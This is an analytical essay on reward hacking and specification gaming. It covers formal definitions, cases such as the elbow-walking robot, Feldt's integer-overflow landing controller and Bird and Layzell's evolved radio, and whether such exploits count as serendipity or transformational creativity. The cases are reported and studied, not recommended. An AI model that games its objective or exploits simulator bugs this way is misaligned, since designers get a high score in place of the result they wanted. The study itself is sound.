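Computer scientists have tried to define mathematically what it means for an objective to come apart from what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare two reward functions, the objective that the program optimizes, which they call a proxy, and the true reward. Let $J_{\text{obj}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the average total rewards that a policy π earns under each. The pair is *hackable* if the set of available policies contains some π and π′ such that

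$$J_{\text{obj}}(\pi') > J_{\text{obj}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

In other words, by switching from π to π′ the program can raise its score while making the true result worse.

One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point but rewards the robot only for the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | Score on the objective | True reward |
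|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |

The robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have those two clean. If the owner instead rewards it for both the attic and the bedroom, and the robot makes a definite choice about each room, no change of plan can raise the score while lowering the true reward.

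Hacking becomes possible again if the robot may choose at random. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both the objective and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the attic nine times out of ten earns 0.9 on the objective and 1.9 in true reward. A robot that switched from the second policy to the first would improve its score and leave the house dirtier. Skalse and colleagues prove that if all policies are available, including random ones, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy in the same order or one of them is constant. This is because total reward is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a program can nearly always trade a little of one thing for a lot of another.

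This definition supports the argument from value less than one might expect, because it compares policies, and the worse policy can still have some value. The robot that cleans only the attic, for example, has cleaned a room that the owner wanted clean.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that Skalse and colleagues' standard for a safe objective is too strict to be realistic. They also want a definition to say how bad a result must be before it counts as hacking. Their solution is to compare the program with a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving that the designers had in mind when they chose the objective. The objective must correlate with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. This excludes absurd cases, such as rewarding a program for the exact opposite of what you want and then complaining that it hacked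 the reward. Hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the objective does worse than the base policy:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

In one test, a program controlled a few self-driving cars among many human drivers. The designers wanted short journeys and set average speed as the objective, which is a sensible substitute as long as everyone drives normally. The program learned to block the slip roads. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely and average speed rose, while the cars waiting to join did not move. The true reward was the negative of total travel time. It was −2,280 for the base policy, which imitated human driving, and −57,380 for the program, about 25 times worse.

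Later work has adopted this approach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition and calls it less strict than the 2022 definition. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains programs against a set of plausible objectives that correlate well enough with the true reward, so that a flaw in any one of them matters less.

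Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a strange solution is not a hack if it serves the designers better than ordinary behaviour would. Whether a solution counts as a hack depends on the evaluator, because the mathematics works with any true reward. The objective and the true reward are identical for a lodger who lives in the attic and never goes downstairs, so the robot that cleans only the attic is perfect for that lodger.

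### The robot that walked on its elbows

The elbow-walking robot tests the second step, because it looks like an exploit but its designers may have got what they asked for. It comes from *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), in which Cully, Clune and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after an injury. An injured animal tries different ways of moving until it finds one that hurts less. To let the robot do something similar, they used simulation to prepare a large collection of gaits for it to try when its usual gait stopped working.

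An evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites sorted the six-legged robot's gaits by the fraction of time each foot touched the ground. Each foot could have a value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and the algorithm looked for the fastest gait for each one. It began with random gaits, each described by 36 numbers that controlled the movement of the joints. At each step it picked a stored gait, altered a copy at random, and simulated the result to measure the robot's speed and how long each foot touched the ground. It kept the new gait if it was faster than the one stored for that combination, or if none was stored. After 40 million steps, which took about two weeks on one computer, the collection held roughly 13,000 gaits.

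The collection worked well on the physical robot. After losing a leg, the robot moved at about 0.04 metres per second with a standard hand-designed gait. By trying out promising gaits from the collection, it typically reached 0.21 metres per second. It adapted to the various kinds of damage in about a minute.

One of the 15,625 combinations required all six feet to touch the ground 0% of the time. Lehman and colleagues report that the team thought this impossible. When the algorithm found a gait for it anyway, the team watched the video and saw that the simulated robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows, with its feet in the air. The feet may have touched the ground at the start, but the simulation ignored the first few tenths of a second to measure only the settled gait.

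The elbow walk was possible because the simulator did not enforce the team's assumption that a robot needs its feet to walk. But it did not obviously miss what the team wanted, since they had asked for the fastest gait in every slot, including this one, and had not forbidden the robot to walk upside down.

Cully and colleagues describe the sorting as a way of recording how much each leg is involved in a gait. A robot that walks on its elbows is using its legs, but the collection records it as using none of them. A robot with badly damaged legs might pick this gait because it appears not to use the legs. In that respect the measure did not serve its purpose, even though the robot satisfied the request as written.

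Karl Sims's 1994 work contains a clearer failure. Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and rewarded them for their average speed over the ground during ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to travel further. They were no odder than the elbow-walker, but unlike it they could not keep going, because a tower can fall over only once.

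### Four cases and their evaluators

The table below applies the distinction between evaluators to the elbow walk and three cases from earlier sections. The classification by Lehman and colleagues and Lee Sedol's praise come from the sources. The other verdicts are this report's applications of the theories.

| Case | Value by the objective | Value by the designer's intent | Value to the wider community |
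|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow walk | Yes, it was a fast gait with no foot contact | Probably, since the team wanted a gait for every combination | Yes, Lehman and colleagues class it as a valid solution |
| Block flip | Yes, it earned the grasping reward | No, the blocks remained unstacked | Not as a way of stacking, though researchers use it as an example |
| Distant move in five-in-a-row | Yes, it won matches | Unclear, because the student and the teacher may have wanted different things | Doubtful as play, though it exposed a weakness in the other programs |
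| Move 37 | Yes, it helped to win the game | Yes, DeepMind wanted a program that wins at Go | Yes, Lee Sedol called AlphaGo creative |

If the test is the designer's intent, the argument excludes the block flip. Whether it excludes the distant move depends on who counts as the designer. The student who entered the network presumably wanted it to win, and it did. Miikkulainen, who set the competition for his class, presumably wanted programs that could play the game. The elbow walk passes unless we insist that foot contact was only a stand-in for using the legs, and Move 37 clearly passes because it gave DeepMind what it wanted.

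Researchers often retell the story of the block flip, but this doesn't show that the community values the flip as a solution. In Csikszentmihalyi's terms, the field has admitted the story as a warning about rewards, not flipping as a technique for stacking blocks. On present judgement, the argument therefore excludes the flipped block whether the designer or the community decides its value. It excludes Schoenauer's rocks and Punch's superimposed atoms for the same reason.

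## Unintended results that are valued later

The flipped block and the piles of impossible rock are currently judged to have no value as solutions, but people sometimes find a use for a result that nobody wanted at first. Theories of serendipity try to explain how this happens. They also bear on who deserves credit for an exploit that later proves useful, and on whether anyone can be certain that an exploit has no value.

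### Accident and sagacity

The writer Horace Walpole coined "serendipity" in a 1754 letter, after a fairy tale about three princes of Serendip. The Paris Review's *The Invention of Serendipity* (2016) quotes the letter, in which the princes keep discovering, "by accidents and sagacity", things they were not looking for. One of them infers that a mule blind in the right eye recently passed by, because the grass had been eaten only on the left of the road, where it was worse. Walpole added that finding something you are looking for does not count, a condition that Word Histories (2017) also quotes.

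The sociologist Robert Merton, who brought the word "serendipity" into the social sciences in the 1940s, cared more about what a discovery leads to. *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) quotes his definition, which requires an observation to be unanticipated, anomalous and "strategic". The researcher must come across it while investigating something else, existing theory must not explain it, and following it up must lead to a new theory or extend an old one. In their later history of the word, Merton and Elinor Barber added a social condition, writing that chance favours prepared minds, especially in places where they meet one another in unplanned ways.

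Merton privately thought Walpole's condition "too restrictive", according to a note quoted in Yaqub's *Serendipity* (2016). Yaqub spent six months in Merton's archive, collected 118 examples there, and sorted them by whether the researchers had a particular problem in mind and by what the result turned out to solve.

| Type | Researcher's aim | What the result solved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
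| Walpolian | A particular problem | A different problem | Investigators of a mustard gas explosion in 1943 noticed that soldiers' white blood cell counts had fallen, which led to chemotherapy |
| Mertonian | A particular problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear, who wanted more stable rubber, let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Bushian | No particular problem | An existing problem | Constantin Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands and found saccharin |
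| Stephanian | No particular problem | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a coated flask that cracked without flying apart, and later made safety glass |

Copeland (2019) argues in *On Serendipity in Science* that all serendipitous discoveries share an "oblique" relationship between the outcome and the intentions behind the work. Even Goodyear's discovery qualifies, because he had no theory about heating rubber when he used the stove. Copeland also argues that people can call a discovery serendipitous only after it has produced something valuable.

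Copeland's best evidence is a case in which two scientists, Thomas and Kellner, independently noticed that their laboratory rabbits' ears had gone floppy. Both thought this worth investigating, but only Thomas pursued it far enough to discover how the enzyme papain affects the cartilage in rabbits' ears. Kellner turned to other research, and Copeland calls his case "serendipity lost". By the same reasoning, an exploit that someone finds curious and then forgets is not yet a discovery.

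### A model of serendipity in computers

The serendipity researcher Pek van Andel doubts that a computer could ever be serendipitous by itself. Once someone can program serendipity, he argues, it is no longer serendipity, and the most a program can do is alert its user to something unforeseen. Corneli and colleagues agree that nobody can produce serendipity on demand. But they think that good design can raise a system's potential for it, and they divide the process into six phases, illustrated by the invention of Post-it notes at the company 3M:

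1. *Perception*: evidence of an event enters the system. The chemist Spencer Silver used too much of one ingredient and made an adhesive that stuck easily but peeled off again.
2. *Attention*: the system directs its processing power to the event. Silver experimented with the adhesive and gave seminars about it throughout the company.
3. *Interest*: the system judges the event relevant to its existing goals and considers it in a new context. Art Fry, who had heard a seminar, wanted a bookmark that would not fall out of his book at choir practice.
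4. *Explanation*: the system builds a model that predicts what will happen in the new context. Fry experimented until he could make a bookmark that left no residue.
5. *Bridge*: the system connects the explanation to a problem that it solves. Fry stuck a piece of bookmark on a report with a question written on it, his supervisor wrote the answer on the same piece, and Fry realised that he had invented a sticky note.
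6. *Valuation*: the system judges the solution by some existing standard. Colleagues walked through deep snow to get another pad.

The process can return to earlier phases, and chance can affect any of them. The bridge may lead to a problem the system already had or to an entirely new one. Corneli and colleagues represent problems as objective functions, so a system must generate a new objective to find a new problem. An ordinary optimizer cannot do that because it keeps the objective it was given.

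They score a system by marking each phase YES, SOME or NO. DAYDREAMER, a program that simulates daydreaming, gets YES for four phases and SOME for perception and valuation. In one daydream, its goal is to meet the actor Harrison Ford. After a car accident in which it exchanges telephone numbers with the other driver, it infers that it could meet Ford by crashing into him. A pocket calculator gets SOME for perception, since it accepts input, and NO for the other phases.

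A calculator is easy to exclude, so this is a modest test of the model, and the marks depend on how the researchers read each system. In an earlier draft they tried to devise a numerical measure, but they gave it up because a system's potential for serendipity depends heavily on its surroundings.

Corneli and colleagues are strict about what counts as a bridge. One version of HR, a program that invents mathematical conjectures, checked each new counterexample against every conjecture it had not yet settled. Occasionally a counterexample to one conjecture also refuted another. Corneli and colleagues do not count this as a bridge, because HR happened to have the right conjecture stored. They consider even the evidence for the interest phase weak, because HR applied the same routine every time. MAP-Elites, the algorithm that produced the elbow-walking robot, has the same weakness. It may alter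 a gait from one slot and store the result in another, but it follows the same procedure for every gait.

### The overflow that landed an aeroplane

Lehman and colleagues call it "unintended debugging" when evolution exploits a fault that the researchers did not know about. One team evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Evolution reduced the robots to a handful of cells, which made the steps so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator corrected this by pushing the cells upwards, and the robots used the added energy to vibrate across the floor. This unwanted movement showed the team what to fix. They raised the minimum size, changed how the simulator chose its time steps, and added damping on contact with the ground.

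The case with the largest consequences began in 1997, when Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to stop planes as they land on an aircraft carrier. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums, and a controller slows the plane by varying the pressure on the drums. The software had to stop the plane quickly without damaging it or hurting the pilot. Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to need many generations.

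Instead, nearly perfect controllers appeared almost at once, and they worked even for heavy bombers. This made Feldt suspicious. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The controllers were applying a force too large for the computer to store, and the stored value rolled over to zero, as an old mileage counter does after 99,999. As a result, the simulator sometimes registered no force on the plane, the cable or the pilot, and it gave a perfect score for a gentle landing to controllers that would have been disastrous on a real ship.

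Feldt's work on this experiment led to theories about using evolution to test software for bugs and unusual behaviour, and to help engineers refine their requirements. Lehman and colleagues report that other researchers later recognised these theories as important early contributions to search-based software engineering.

In Yaqub's terms, this was Walpolian serendipity, because Feldt was working on brakes and found something useful for testing software. The case of OSCAR-6, a simulated robot arm, is harder to classify. Researchers wanted the arm to reach a point in the air, but after they modified the simulator, evolution took five times as long. The arm's main motor no longer worked, and the arm was instead slowly turning its elbow away from the target and then whipping it back, letting inertia swing the whole robot round. This solved the original problem by an unexpected route, which is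 Mertonian, but it also revealed a bug nobody had been looking for.

Corneli and colleagues sometimes score a machine and its human audience separately, as they did for *Colloquy of Mobiles*, a 1968 artwork whose moving parts responded to light and sound. The machines got SOME for the first four phases and NO for the last two, while the audience got at least SOME for all six. The table below applies their definitions to Feldt's experiment in the same way, but Corneli and colleagues did not assign the marks in it.

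| Phase | The evolutionary algorithm | Feldt |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | SOME: it receives a score for each controller | YES: he saw nearly perfect scores far too early |
| Attention | SOME: it breeds more from high scorers | YES: he checked the algorithm and then the simulator |
| Interest | SOME: it treats high scores as relevant to its goal, but in no new context | YES: he treated the scores as a sign of a fault |
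| Explanation | NO: it has no model of why the force came out as zero | YES: he traced the scores to the overflow |
| Bridge | NO: its only problem is braking | YES: he connected the result to software testing |
| Valuation | NO: it has no second problem whose solution it could judge | YES: he and later researchers found the idea useful |

### Who deserves the credit

The table supports the view that the credit belongs to Feldt. Copeland holds that insight separates serendipity from mere luck, and that people deserve credit for it. Yaqub describes a 1912 lecture at which William Ramsay passed electricity through newly discovered gases to show their colours. About 500 people attended, but only Georges Claude saw the effect's commercial value, and he later made the first neon light. Feldt resembles Claude, since another researcher might have fixed the simulator and carried on.

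But Ramsay deserves credit for the gases, even though he missed their use. Copeland describes discovery as a process that often involves many people, and she gives examples of contributors whom others overlooked. James Watson's memoir presents his coming across Rosalind Franklin's images of DNA as good fortune. Many people now see Franklin as a fellow scientist who contributed to the discovery, so Watson's use of the images has come to look more like luck in benefiting from her work than wisdom in seeing the worth of a chance find.

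Franklin understood crystallography and was investigating the structure of DNA, while Feldt's algorithm had no information about bugs or software testing. In this respect the algorithm was more like the mould that landed in Alexander Fleming's dish and led to penicillin, and people don't credit the mould with the discovery. Someone who thinks machines can be creative could argue that people also mistake optimizers for lucky finds when they are contributors, but this difference undermines the comparison with Franklin.

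The algorithm did do more than the mould. It tried many controllers and kept those that scored well, so the overflow spread through the population because it worked, whereas nothing in Fleming's experiment selected the mould for its ability to kill bacteria. The only fluke was that the overflow would be useful for something other than braking.

A third possibility is that the credit belongs to whoever wrote the program. Boden mentions the common objection that a computer does only what its program tells it to do, and replies that if programmers could tell a computer explicitly what to do, there would be no bugs. She also cites AARON, a program that makes coloured pictures. Its creator, Harold Cohen, considers himself a first-class colourist but AARON a world-class one. Feldt's case fits her reply unusually well because the result depended on a bug.

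The disagreement is easier to resolve if we separate the three things that might deserve credit. Feldt had the idea of using evolution to test software. It was new and useful, and he arrived at it deliberately, so it meets even Livingston's requirement that a creative person use the means intentionally. Discovering the bug took both the algorithm, which found numbers that triggered it, and Feldt, who recognised what had happened. The algorithm alone produced the braking controller, so creativity went into it only if a process without understanding can be creative.

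A machine might one day do Feldt's part as well. Corneli and colleagues describe HRL, a version of HR in which several copies exchange findings. One copy generated the conjecture that every even number is the sum of two primes, another produced 2 as a counterexample, and the first revised the conjecture to exclude 2. The result is Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Corneli and colleagues count this as a bridge, because an exception led the program to a new problem. In another exchange, one copy produced the platypus as a counterexample to the conjecture that no animal both lays eggs and produces milk, and the copies then jointly classified the platypus as a non-animal.

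### Whether the value of an exploit is ever settled

If creativity requires value, and any exploit, including Schoenauer's rocks, might later turn out to be valuable, it seems that nobody can ever be certain that an exploit is not creative.

One reply is that a judgement of creativity is always relative to an evaluator and a time. Boden gives two examples of people whose work was later recognised as hugely valuable. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh sold only one painting in his lifetime. Boden does not herself conclude that judgements of creativity are relative in this way, but the conclusion fits her view that identifying creativity takes social judgement. On this reading, "the rocks are not creative" is short for something like "the rocks have no value to geologists today, so geologists today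 should not call them creative". That claim can be settled now, and it will remain true even if geologists in fifty years value the rocks.

If value is relative to a time, as this reply holds, then Semmelweis's idea had no value for the doctors who rejected it, and we could not say that they were wrong about it. Yet handwashing would have saved their patients whether or not they believed him. It seems more accurate to say that the idea was valuable all along and that later doctors corrected a mistake. Van Gogh is a harder case, because people disagree about whether a painting can be good before anyone thinks it is. The view that value is relative to a time fits Benedictus's flask best. The flask did not change between the day he dropped it and the day he heard about people injured by flying glass in car accidents, but by then he had a problem it could solve.

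Feldt's controller differs from all of these because people still judge it a terrible brake, as they did in 1997. They came to value it for exposing a fault in the simulator. The value requirement can accommodate this if we specify what the value is for. The controller is useful for testing code, and that later judgement doesn't make it any less certain that the controller is worthless for stopping planes.

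However, a defender of the value requirement cannot accept just any purpose. A random string of letters is the standard example of something original that isn't creative, but it makes a good password. If being useful for something, to someone, at some time were enough, the requirement would exclude almost nothing. The natural restriction is to count only the purpose for which someone made or chose the thing. A random string would then meet the requirement if someone generated it as a password, but not if a monkey typed it by chance.

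Under that restriction, Feldt's later insight does not make the original evolutionary run more creative, since the run selected controllers for braking. This agrees with Dorin and Korb's view that whatever makes an activity creative must belong to the activity itself. It is also compatible with Copeland's account, which treats serendipity as a property of the whole process, including its outcome, and not of the first observation alone. A software tester could now reward evolution for making the same simulator overflow, in which case the enormous force would be the intended result and no longer an exploit.

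## The case that breaking the rules of a search space is transformational creativity

Exploits look like good candidates for transformational creativity, Boden's term for changing the rules of a conceptual space, because they usually violate something the designers took for granted. Popov and colleagues assumed that a block could be high off the table only if the arm was holding it, and Feldt assumed that his simulator would register a huge force as huge. Boden's main evidence that a machine can transform a space is a circuit that scored well as an oscillator by working as a radio. This circuit is also an exploit, though she does not call it one.

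### The evolved radio

An oscillator is a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally set its frequency with a resistor that controls how fast a capacitor releases its charge, but large capacitors are hard to build into a chip. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25 kHz (25,000 cycles a second) oscillator without capacitors.

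He used real hardware instead of a simulation. His "evolvable motherboard" held ten transistors and a grid of electronic switches, and a computer could set the switches to wire the transistors together in any arrangement. An evolutionary algorithm bred the switch settings. To score each candidate, the computer set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle, and sampled the output 20 times over the next 2 milliseconds. If the frequency was above 60 Hz, the score was

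$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right).$$

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest frequencies in the samples. The constant *k* converts frequency into volts. The fraction is larger for a steadier signal, and the bracket is larger for one closer to the target. For example, a signal that averages 20 kHz and whose lowest frequency is 90% of its highest scores 0.9 × 20/25, or 72%, of the maximum for frequency. Below 60 Hz only strength counted, so that the 50 Hz hum of the British mains could not pass as oscillation.

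Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate, as Layzell confirmed in early trials that rewarded only oscillation. He therefore gave some credit for any strong output, even noise, to get evolution started. Like the partial rewards in the block-stacking task, this created a loophole.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score, and a circuit scored the same whether it generated a signal or relayed one.

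A radio receiver needs an aerial and a very high input impedance, so that it draws almost no current from the faint signal. The printed metal tracks on the motherboard acted as the aerial, and an open switch supplied an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The researchers confirmed the high impedance by holding a hand near the circuits. In many circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose and stayed high until the person moved away or touched earth. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" that let a circuit pick up radio frequencies.

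Layzell had supplied the transistors as components and the switches only to connect them, but the radios used the switches and the board as components too. Bird and Layzell compare this to the evolution of the mammalian ear, in which a bone that supported the gills of fish later propped up the jaw and then transmitted sound.

### What Pattee and Cariani thought a program could not do

The radio matters to Boden because many people think a program can never leave the space it starts in. Her general reply is that a program can include rules for changing its own rules, as evolutionary programs do. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee and Peter Cariani make a more specific objection that this reply does not answer.

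As Boden reports it, the skeptics accept that a poor light sensor can evolve into a good one, and that a program can imitate the process. But they deny that a program can produce the first light sensor. In biology, this happens when a mutation happens to make a body sensitive to light. The light was always there, but it made no difference to the organism before. In a program, the programmer has already decided what kinds of input there are. If light is not one of them, no series of mutations will produce an eye.

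Pattee gives the reasoning behind this in his chapter of *Complexity, Language, and Life* (1986), edited by Casti and Karlqvist. He treats sense organs, and even enzymes, as measuring devices that respond to a complicated pattern with a simple, repeatable action. An enzyme, for example, recognises one kind of molecule and typically changes a single chemical bond in it. Genes control how these devices are built, so a mutation can change what an organism can detect. A computer program, by contrast, needs its types of input, output and operation fixed beforehand. Pattee found this limitation in existing simulations of evolution, including one he had helped to build. That simulation had no explicit fitness function, but its organisms still could not evolve new ways of measuring their surroundings.

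Cariani's thesis, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions*, distinguishes devices that adapt only their computations from devices that also construct their own sensors and effectors, the parts through which they act on the world. It also discusses "emergence relative to a model", a test of whether something new has appeared in a system that an observer models with a set of variables. If the system's behaviour changes and the observer has to add a variable to keep predicting it, something new has emerged; otherwise, the system has only recombined what it already had.

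The radio passes this test. Someone who modelled the motherboard as transistors and switches could not have predicted the output without adding the radio waves in the room. Layzell's real oscillators were also hard to model. They did not oscillate in simulation, even though the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the hardware.

Bird and Layzell agree with the objection about simulations. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify how each stimulus affects each sensor, and will include only the parts of the world that seem relevant. Taylor (2003), in *Sensor Evolution in Artificial Systems*, makes the same complaint about most artificial evolution and proposes a model with a less rigid boundary between organism and environment. The problem persists in robotics, where sensor evolution often still means choosing from a library of sensors that the designer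 supplies, according to *Metasensor* (2024).

### Whether anyone could do it on purpose

Boden concludes that genuine transformation can sometimes happen in AI. She allows that Pattee and Cariani may be right about pure simulations, but AI also includes systems that evolve in physical hardware. One of these produced a new sensor, which they had said only biology could do.

This is a good reply to the objection as she states it, but Pattee's own conclusion is milder. He thinks it may be practical to let an artificial system build real measuring devices and adapt to the natural environment. He worries that the result would no longer be a model of evolution, because it would seem to be real evolution. The radio fits his theory well, since the new sense appeared in an experiment where the algorithm could use the physics of the room.

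Boden still doubts that researchers could produce a transformation like this deliberately. She thinks too many accidents contributed to the radio. Nobody trying to evolve a radio would have thought of the order in which the computer had set the switches, for example, or of a soldering iron that happened to be plugged in nearby.

In the original paper, however, these oddities belong to circuits that really oscillated. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again only after the computer reset the switches in the original order, whether or not the iron was on. Bird and Layzell suspect that this order left a particular charge in the circuit. The radios needed an aerial, a high impedance and a source of signals, and an engineer who wanted to evolve a radio would probably think of all three. Boden's doubt may still be right, but the radio supports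 it less than she suggests.

An older experiment gives a more direct reason to question it. Bird and Di Paolo's *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* describes a night in 1956 or 1957 when the cybernetics pioneers Gordon Pask and Stafford Beer grew what Pask called an "ear" in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution. When they passed a current between platinum electrodes in the dish, iron threads grew where the current was strongest, and threads that carried no current dissolved. Vibration, temperature and magnetic fields also affected the growth. To see whether the threads could learn to respond to sound, they hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street to pick up the dawn traffic, and rewarded the dish with extra current, which allowed more growth but did not determine its form.

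In later experiments, Pask trained a dish in about half a day to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He also grew systems that detected magnetism and differences in acidity. Pask and Beer had chosen hearing as their goal before they started, so it seems people can aim for a new sensor and get one. This evidence has weaknesses, because Beer could not later remember exactly how they had delivered the rewards, and Bird and Layzell knew of no other device before their radio that had constructed a new sensor in this way.

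Bird and Layzell think such a device must operate in the physical world and be made of parts that have no fixed function and are sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. A researcher can deliberately arrange all three conditions without knowing which sense will appear. This is less than Boden requires, but it makes the result more than a lucky accident.

### Bugs that were in the program all along

Many of the best-known exploits happened inside simulations, and Boden does not claim that the radio answers the objection for those cases. Feldt's controllers, for example, exploited the way the simulator had always handled oversized numbers, and did not become sensitive to anything new in the world.

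A critic could deny that this was a transformation because a simulator is a finite piece of code. An observer who modelled all of it would never have to add a variable, however strange the controllers became, so by Cariani's test evolution only recombined what was already there. Nobody had a comparable description of Layzell's laboratory. Bird and Layzell argue that the number of possible stimuli in the physical world is infinite, and that the device determines which of them are useful. On this view, the radio was a transformation, while the overflow was a surprising find within an existing space.

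A program may change how it searches without changing the space it searches. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, study a simulated network of units that each have two possible states. The network repeatedly settles into a stable pattern, and learning makes it more likely to settle into similar patterns again, until it reaches the same one from any starting point. They argue that this process is creative. Learning changes which pattern the network reaches, but a network of *N* units has $2^N$ possible patterns both before and after learning.

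The best reply on behalf of simulated exploits is that the radio waves were already there too. The computers in the laboratory were giving off signals, and the tracks on the board could act as an aerial. Evolution did not change the laws of physics, just as Feldt's controllers did not change the simulator's arithmetic. Kekulé changed a rule in the way chemists thought about molecules, and Boden counts that as the standard case of transformation, even though benzene molecules had always been rings.

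If a conceptual space is a shared style of thinking, as Boden says, then the rules that matter are the ones people accept, and an exploit can break them in a simulator as well as in a laboratory. Feldt's model of his problem included planes, cables and forces. To explain the perfect scores, he had to add the largest number the computer could store. Relative to his original model, the overflow passes Cariani's test, as the radio does.

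This reply shows that transformation in Boden's sense does not require physical contact with the world, but the thinking that changed was Feldt's. Kekulé had accepted the rule that he dropped, whereas the assumption that large forces would register as large was never part of the evolutionary algorithm. An exploit in a simulator can therefore lead people to transform their ideas even if the optimizer transformed nothing, unless the optimizer's work should also be judged within the designers' space. Formal versions of Boden's theory are meant to make the choice of space explicit.

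Whatever anyone thought about it, the radio circuit gained a connection to its surroundings that earlier circuits did not use. Cariani (2001), in *Symbols and dynamics in the brain*, says that a system has "epistemic autonomy" to the extent that it constructs itself and determines how it exchanges information with its surroundings. The radio has some of this autonomy, while Feldt's controllers, which exploited the overflow, have none.

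The distant move in five-in-a-row falls somewhere between the two. It worked because the opponents' computers had limited memory, a physical limit that was not part of the game's rules. The network never sensed that limit, but its moves gained a new effect on its opponents, so in Cariani's terms it came closer to acquiring an effector than a sensor.

### Transformed items and transformed styles

Boden concedes that exploration and transformation have no sharp boundary. This makes some of these cases easier to place, because a change of rule can be more or less fundamental. The flipped block violated a small assumption about how one block could get off the table, so it is close to the amateur painter's minor departures from a lesson. The radio violated the assumption that a circuit's behaviour depends on its components, not on whatever else is in the room. Conventional engineers rely on that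 assumption and take care to insulate the parts of a system from side effects.

Boden also distinguishes between transforming an item and transforming a style. Her example is Karl Sims's image-breeding program, whose mutations can join two whole image-generating programs or put one inside the other, so an image may look nothing like its parents. Boden has no doubt that the program transforms images. But a style is a general pattern that someone keeps up and explores over time, and Sims's program cannot do this because the next mutation may add something unrelated. People who try to steer it towards particular colours or shapes are soon disappointed.

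The sculptor William Latham allowed only small mutations in his program, such as a change to a single number. He could not have imagined the resulting images, but they were recognisably in his style. Boden suggests that a program could combine the two methods by making the drastic mutations very rare, so that small ones explore a style and an occasional large one changes it.

By this standard, many exploits are at most transformed items. GenProg's empty list broke the assumption that a sorting program returns the numbers it receives, but it left nothing more to explore. The radio was more promising because, if Bird is right that a single mutation made reception possible, later generations could have improved on it in small steps, much as Boden imagines. But a circuit that amplifies signals from nearby computers is useless as an oscillator in a room without them, and Bird and Layzell acknowledge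 that circuits evolved in this way do not always work in other conditions.

An exploit can also open a space for other people, as happened in the history of the radio. Some years earlier, Adrian Thompson had evolved a circuit on a small corner of a chip to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one. The circuit used none of the timing components that a conventional design would need. Instead it relied on loops and on a subtle physical property of the chip, possibly stray capacitance, and normal design rules forbid relying on either. The circuit did exactly what Thompson wanted, but it was an exploit in that it used a gap between the rules engineers assume and what the hardware allows.

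Thompson's result led Layzell to think that evolution might build an oscillator without capacitors, and the research that followed produced more strange circuits. People carried the idea from one experiment to the next, and neither algorithm had access to the other's results.

Thompson's circuit also meets Boden's requirement of value better than the radio does. The radio failed as an oscillator, and people value it mainly as evidence about evolution. Thompson's circuit did its job with less silicon than a conventional design, and other engineers could build on it.

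## The case that a loophole only explores the space that was actually built

Every exploit was possible before the optimizer found it. The simulator in which Popov and colleagues trained their arm already allowed blocks to lie upside down, and Feldt's simulator already mishandled very large forces. The optimizers changed neither simulator. If transformational creativity means changing the rules of a space, then an optimizer that finds a loophole has explored a space that was larger or stranger than the designers believed, but has not transformed it.

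This argument relies on a distinction between the *implemented space*, the solutions that the code, simulator or physical apparatus allows, and the *intended space*, the solutions that the designers had in mind or would have accepted. Boden compares exploration to coming across a village that was on the map all along. An exploit is like a village that was there but missing from the designers' map. Popov and colleagues report that the agent's input in the block task included the orientation of each block, so the agent could register an upside-down block from its first attempt.

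The argument also explains why exploits astonish people. Boden reserves astonishment for ideas that had seemed impossible. The team behind the six-legged robot had assumed that walking without foot contact was impossible, but that assumption did not limit the algorithm's search. Their astonishment came from their own assumption, and they would have been just as astonished if a colleague had pointed out the mistake.

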